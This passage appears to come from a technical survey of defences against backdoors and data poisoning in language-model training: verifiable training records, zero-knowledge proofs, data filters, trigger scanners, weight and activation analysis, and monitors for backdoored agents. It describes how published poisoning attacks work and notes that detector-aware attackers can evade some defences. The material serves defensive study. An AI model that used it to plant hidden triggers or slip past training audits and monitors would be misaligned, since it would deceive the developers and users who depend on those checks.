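Most research on replay is instead about how a company can prove to outsiders what data it trained a model on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the company give an auditor its data, code and saved checkpoints. The order of the data depends on a hash of the dataset, which makes it hard to invent a matching training history afterwards.

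Their cheapest test uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they compare the loss on d with the average loss on held-out text:

M(d, W) = average held-out loss − loss on d

This number should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the examples. This test and the check on the data order together take about 1.3% of the computation of the original run. The auditor retrains any stretch of the run that looks suspicious and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the reported ones.

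Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The memorisation test can't find added text, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Retraining did reveal added text of a different kind when it increased the data between two checkpoints by 5%, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues hold only 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

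*Training Witnesses*, released in September 2026, describes a system that records every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step, and of the examples in the batch. The system signs each entry and links it to the previous one. It draws a number to decide whether to check a step only after recording the result, so a trainer can't cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked. A check reruns the declared training program from the recorded state.

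Computing a full cryptographic hash of the weights at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q and hashes the much smaller product θQ. A change to a row of weights can leave this product the same only if it alters many of those weights. During a check, the system also compares one randomly chosen weight, which is more likely to reveal a change that alters many weights.

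In the tests, trainers secretly replaced, added or removed text throughout a run. The system checked 1% of steps and detected these changes almost every time once the amount of altered text reached what earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. Detection rates closely matched the predictions. Unlike the method of Choi and colleagues, the system also reliably detected added text. The proven guarantee is weaker than these results because it accounts for an attacker who designs changes to escape the fingerprint. When the researchers tried to design such changes for a model with 100 million weights, the fingerprint detected every one they report.

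The largest model in the speed tests had 2 billion weights. The system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. But these tests used only two GPUs, so they don't show how much time and memory the system would add with thousands of workers.

*Training Witnesses* assumes that the entire trainer may be dishonest. Its method shows that each update follows from the examples the trainer declared, but is not designed to identify a dishonest worker. If a compromised worker substituted other examples and declared them as its batch, the replay would match. The developer would still have to compare the recorded batch with the assigned one, which it could do using the examples' fingerprints.

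The system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. Its designers obfuscated the code to make it hard to alter, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. They did not commission a full security audit, but they gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false record. The agent failed, which is weak evidence that a skilled attacker would fail too. A developer with suitable hardware could in principle run the signing program in a trusted execution environment, and would then rely on the assumptions behind attestation instead.

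### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs or making anyone repeat it. The prover turns the calculation into a large set of equations and commits to the values in them. The verifier then issues random challenges, which false values are extremely unlikely to pass. Verification usually takes seconds or less, but producing the proof is slow.

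Early systems such as *zkDL* (2023) and Kaizen (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) proved training steps for small networks. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extended the approach to language models, but only for fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses, rather than proving the training steps.

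| System | What a valid proof certifies | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* | The model came from correct training on a committed dataset | About 15 minutes per step for an image network |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step followed the stated calculation | 122 to 249 seconds per step, 3 to 13 billion weights |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | The model came from a public starting model, the declared program and batches from a committed dataset | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
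| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model reaches a stated score on the auditor's text | 41 to 59 seconds for 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights; 131 seconds for 13 billion |

These times come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that they could find no model size for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. The *zkLLMPoT* times cover only the model's main operations.

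According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a *VeriLoRA* step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. At *VeriLoRA*'s speed, proving that many steps one after another would take 25 to 52 days, and each proof would cover only a small fine-tuning batch. The proof systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs.

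Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of full pretraining are possible if the prover covers only a random sample of the work and checks the GPU's actual arithmetic. The auditor would select 4,605 numbers to check in each large matrix. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. They estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. The scheme is an unbuilt design with thirteen open problems, and they estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away.

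For a developer checking its own workers, these proofs have little advantage over replay. The developer already has the model and the data, so nothing needs to be hidden from it, and recomputing a step takes about as much compute as the original step. Proofs are more useful when the checker, such as an outside regulator, is not allowed to see the data or lacks a machine that can repeat the work.

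As with replay, a proof of a training step exposes substituted data only if the developer requires the proof to cover the assigned batch. A *zkLLMPoT* proof does not cover the training data, and a model with a backdoor could still reach the stated score.

None of these methods certifies that the data are clean. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as showing that someone trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. If the dataset was poisoned before the commitment, training correctly on it includes learning from the poison.

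Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest also proving that a public classifier flags no more than a certain share of a random sample of the data. This could limit how much of an obvious kind of harmful text a dataset contains, but a few hundred poisoned documents are too rare for it to catch reliably. The 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study would make about 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. A random sample of a million would contain only one or two of the 250 poisoned documents, and the classifier would still have to recognise them.

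## Looking for poison in the data and in the finished model

Upstream poisoning passes the earlier checks because every machine does what the developer told it to. The developer can still look for the poison in the text before training, or for its effects in the model afterwards.

### Filtering the training text

Developers already filter web text, mostly to get a better model. Duplicate removal uses hashes to find exact copies of documents and compares short runs of words to find near copies. Quality filters drop text that breaks simple rules, such as a limit on repetition, or that a small language model scores as noise. Anomaly detection looks for documents that differ from the rest. Pallakonda and colleagues list some versions among existing defences that examine a model's internal representation of each training example.

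The published poisons differ in how much they would stand out:

| Poison | Filter that might catch it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Quality filter | Each document contains a long run of random tokens |
| Repeating a confidential prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Repetition rule | The same passage appears twice in one document |
| Favouring a product or a false fact (Zhang and colleagues) | Near-duplicate removal | About 100 million tokens came from a few thousand questions |
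| Secret response taught indirectly (*Winter Soldier*) | None obvious | The secret never appears in the text |

These judgements are based on how the researchers made the documents. The experiments put the poison straight into the training text, so they did not test any filter. Souly and colleagues cite the indirect method as a reason not to rely on filtering alone. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), planted features mostly survived both rewriting by language models and a later filtering step.

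Even a good filter has trouble with a few hundred documents among billions. Suppose a dataset has a billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches all the poison but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It returns a million false alarms. With P poisoned documents, N clean ones, d as the share of the poison that the filter catches and f as its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is:

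P·d / (P·d + N·f)

Here, 250 of the 1,000,250 flagged documents are poisoned, or about one in 4,000. Reading them all at one a minute would take a person about nine working years. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.000025% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

The developer can delete every flagged document without reading it, losing only 0.1% of the clean text. If the filter caught 60% of the poison, 100 poisoned documents would remain, and the gibberish backdoor failed with that many. An imperfect filter can therefore be worth using, as long as it responds to the kind of poison in the data. The developer can test whether it does for known kinds of poison, but not for one nobody has described.

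Fine-tuning data are much easier to check. The same filter would raise about ten false alarms on 10,000 examples, few enough for a person to read. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often verify these datasets by hand, while pretraining datasets are too large to verify fully.

Filtering does nothing about text that a worker substitutes later, unless an attested loader holds the run to the filtered dataset.

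### Searching for the trigger

Tests of the finished model can apply to any kind of attack, because they examine the model's weights or behaviour rather than how it was trained. However, researchers developed the detectors below on backdoors learned from poisoned examples, mostly in fine-tuning. No published study appears to have tested any of them on a backdoor planted through false gradients.

The most direct test is to try many possible triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, compared ways of doing this on about 800 backdoored models. They built these by fine-tuning six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, usually with 10% of the examples poisoned. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label unsafe requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The defender in this comparison has the weights and knows which behaviour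 to look for, but has no training data or clean model.

A token look-up method added each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger found other strings that got past the model's safety training, but never found the planted one.

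In the look-up test, the researchers always included the real trigger among the candidates, so the result shows only how often a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger must also happen to try it, and the number of possible triggers grows quickly with length. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and testing every ordered pair of those tokens on the same prompts would take about 86 billion.

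False triggers were common too. In one setting, 97% of random tokens made a 4-billion-parameter model label unsafe requests as safe, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the planted trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false triggers by also measuring how strongly an input changes the link between the behaviour and the model's weights. They also argue that a model is suspicious in itself if so many random strings can mislead it. That would be a reason to hold back a release, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

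Microsoft's scanner reduces the search by getting the model to reveal candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of them resemble training examples.
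2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It tests whether each string changes the model's internal activity and output in the ways typical of a trigger. For example, the model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, and its answers become more predictable.

The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about once in 18 tries.

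The scanner does less well when the triggered output varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

It is uncertain how well the scanner would work on a model poisoned in pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed the model had learned its backdoor in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples are a much larger share of the data. They also found that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier. Phrases that only resembled the trigger seldom activated the Pythia backdoors of Souly and colleagues, so the search may not be as easy in models poisoned in pretraining.

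The kind of attack matters more for this detector than for any other. A false gradient need not come from any text, so it may leave no memorised example to extract. A worker that substitutes examples trains the model on real text, so the scanner could in principle recover some of that text even if the official dataset never contained it.

### Inspecting internal activity and weights

A detector that doesn't rely on memorised examples would cover both kinds of attack better. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose one that compares the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect everywhere except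 near the backdoor. For a new prompt x, the method adds up the remaining differences over the layers l:

s(x) = Σ ‖r_l(x) − h_l(x)‖

Here h_l is the suspect model's activity at layer l, and r_l is the trained imitation's activity at the same layer. Prompts with high scores are clues to what activates the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts on backdoored models from several families and measured how well the method moved relevant groups to the top, with 1 as a perfect score. For one backdoor that responded to a user's enthusiasm for a particular subject, the better of two versions of the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. An arbitrary string has fewer related prompts than a subject does, which would explain the gap. The researchers had also added some groups related to the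 triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. The method only ranks prompts, so a person still has to decide whether the top ones indicate a backdoor.

It is also possible to look for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary. If ΔW is the change to a weight matrix and x_k is the base model's representation of token k, the raw score σ_k is the length of ΔW·x_k, averaged over related matrices. Fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data, so the method compares this score with its mean μ_k and standard deviation s_k across clean fine-tuned models:

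z_k = (σ_k − μ_k) / s_k

Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, and in all 14 the token with the highest z was part of the trigger. A version of the method that only decides whether a model is backdoored flagged none of six clean models. But the method needs the clean base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. A developer checking a pretraining run has no clean base model, and could substitute an earlier checkpoint only if they knew that the poisoning began after it.

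Khilar found that an attacker who knows this method can defeat it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one attack that used knowledge of their own detector, but it evaded detection only when it also weakened the backdoor.

Mathematicians have also proved that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors from the weights. Khilar points out that these proofs concern certain kinds of network and assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only supply training examples is more limited, since the model has to learn the backdoor from them. One who sends false gradients has more freedom, so methods that work against poisoned data may not work against false gradients. Nobody has shown that a single worker could plant such an undetectable backdoor in a language model.

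Other methods try to detect the backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity. In models with known backdoors, these probes separated triggered from ordinary behaviour almost perfectly, even when the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) breaks internal activity into separate features and finds some that respond almost perfectly to triggered prompts. Switching those features off often fails to stop the behaviour, so features that reliably detect a backdoor may not help remove it. The researchers also had to know the trigger to find the features.

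### Checking what the model does

A backdoor in an agent eventually has to produce an action, which a monitor can check without any access to the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on the agents they had trained to issue a malicious command under a certain condition. They used two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and compared four approaches:

| Approach | What the defender needs | Result |
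|---|---|---|
| Checking each command before it runs | The agent's commands | Caught 100% of malicious commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sampling unlikely outputs | The weights and a way to recognise the command | Command appeared in 2.1% to 4.1% of outputs from poisoned models, never from the clean one |
| Measuring how far the weights moved | The base model and a clean model trained in the same way | Poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far |
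| Safety and factuality benchmarks | A clean model trained in the same way | No reliable difference |

The monitor that checks commands has two stages. A classifier with 66 million weights examines every command and sends the most suspicious ones to a larger model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The classifier alone caught everything but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The second stage reduced that to 1.73% and raised the average delay from 4 to 520 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent issuing 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms.

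The test used only one malicious command, placed in different conversations. The 100% result so far shows that the monitor reliably recognises this command, even though it was not in the classifier's training data. How well the monitor would recognise other malicious commands is unknown.

The sampling test makes the model choose improbable tokens more often, and it sometimes then produces the malicious command without the trigger. The clean model never produced the command in 12,000 attempts. But the researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. The weight comparison needs a clean model trained by the same recipe, which for pretraining could mean paying for a second full run.

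Benchmarks failed because they test ordinary behaviour, which a good backdoor barely changes. Hughes and colleagues were more hopeful about TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of their backdoors changed its score by up to 10 points compared with a clean fine-tuned model. Pallakonda and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.3 points in their 8-billion-parameter models. The type of backdoor may explain the gap, since training a model to change its tone or stop refusing could affect its factual answers more than an added command does. But the defender in *ToxScreen* has no clean model to compare the score with.

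### Who has the advantage

Souly and colleagues argue that publicising poisoning attacks helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. A developer can also scan an old model with methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote the poison.

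Hughes and colleagues are less optimistic, and argue in a post about their research that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Any language model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so, so a search for every unusual response would return many false alarms. Their claim is too strong as a general rule, because the scanners from Microsoft and from Haselhorst and colleagues both found backdoors without being told the behaviour. But Microsoft's scanner works best when the backdoor's output is fixed, and the other scanner needs test prompts close enough to the trigger.

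Acting second therefore helps a defender who has some idea of what to look for or who faces a simple backdoor, but it helps much less against an unknown trigger for a behaviour that nobody thought to test.

The argument also assumes an attacker who can't change the poison later, such as someone who edits web pages. A compromised worker can adapt its attack until training ends, and the official dataset contains no trace of what it did. After training, neither kind of attacker can change the model, and the developer can examine it with no time limit.

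A developer who has kept the dataset can learn more from a scanner than the defenders in these studies could. Once the scanner suggests a possible trigger, the developer can search a billion documents for that exact string, which is a routine computation and avoids the million false alarms of a general filter. If the string turns up in a few hundred suspicious documents, the poison probably came from upstream. If the model responds to a string that isn't in the dataset, the developer has reason to investigate the workers, although indirect poisoning could produce the same result.
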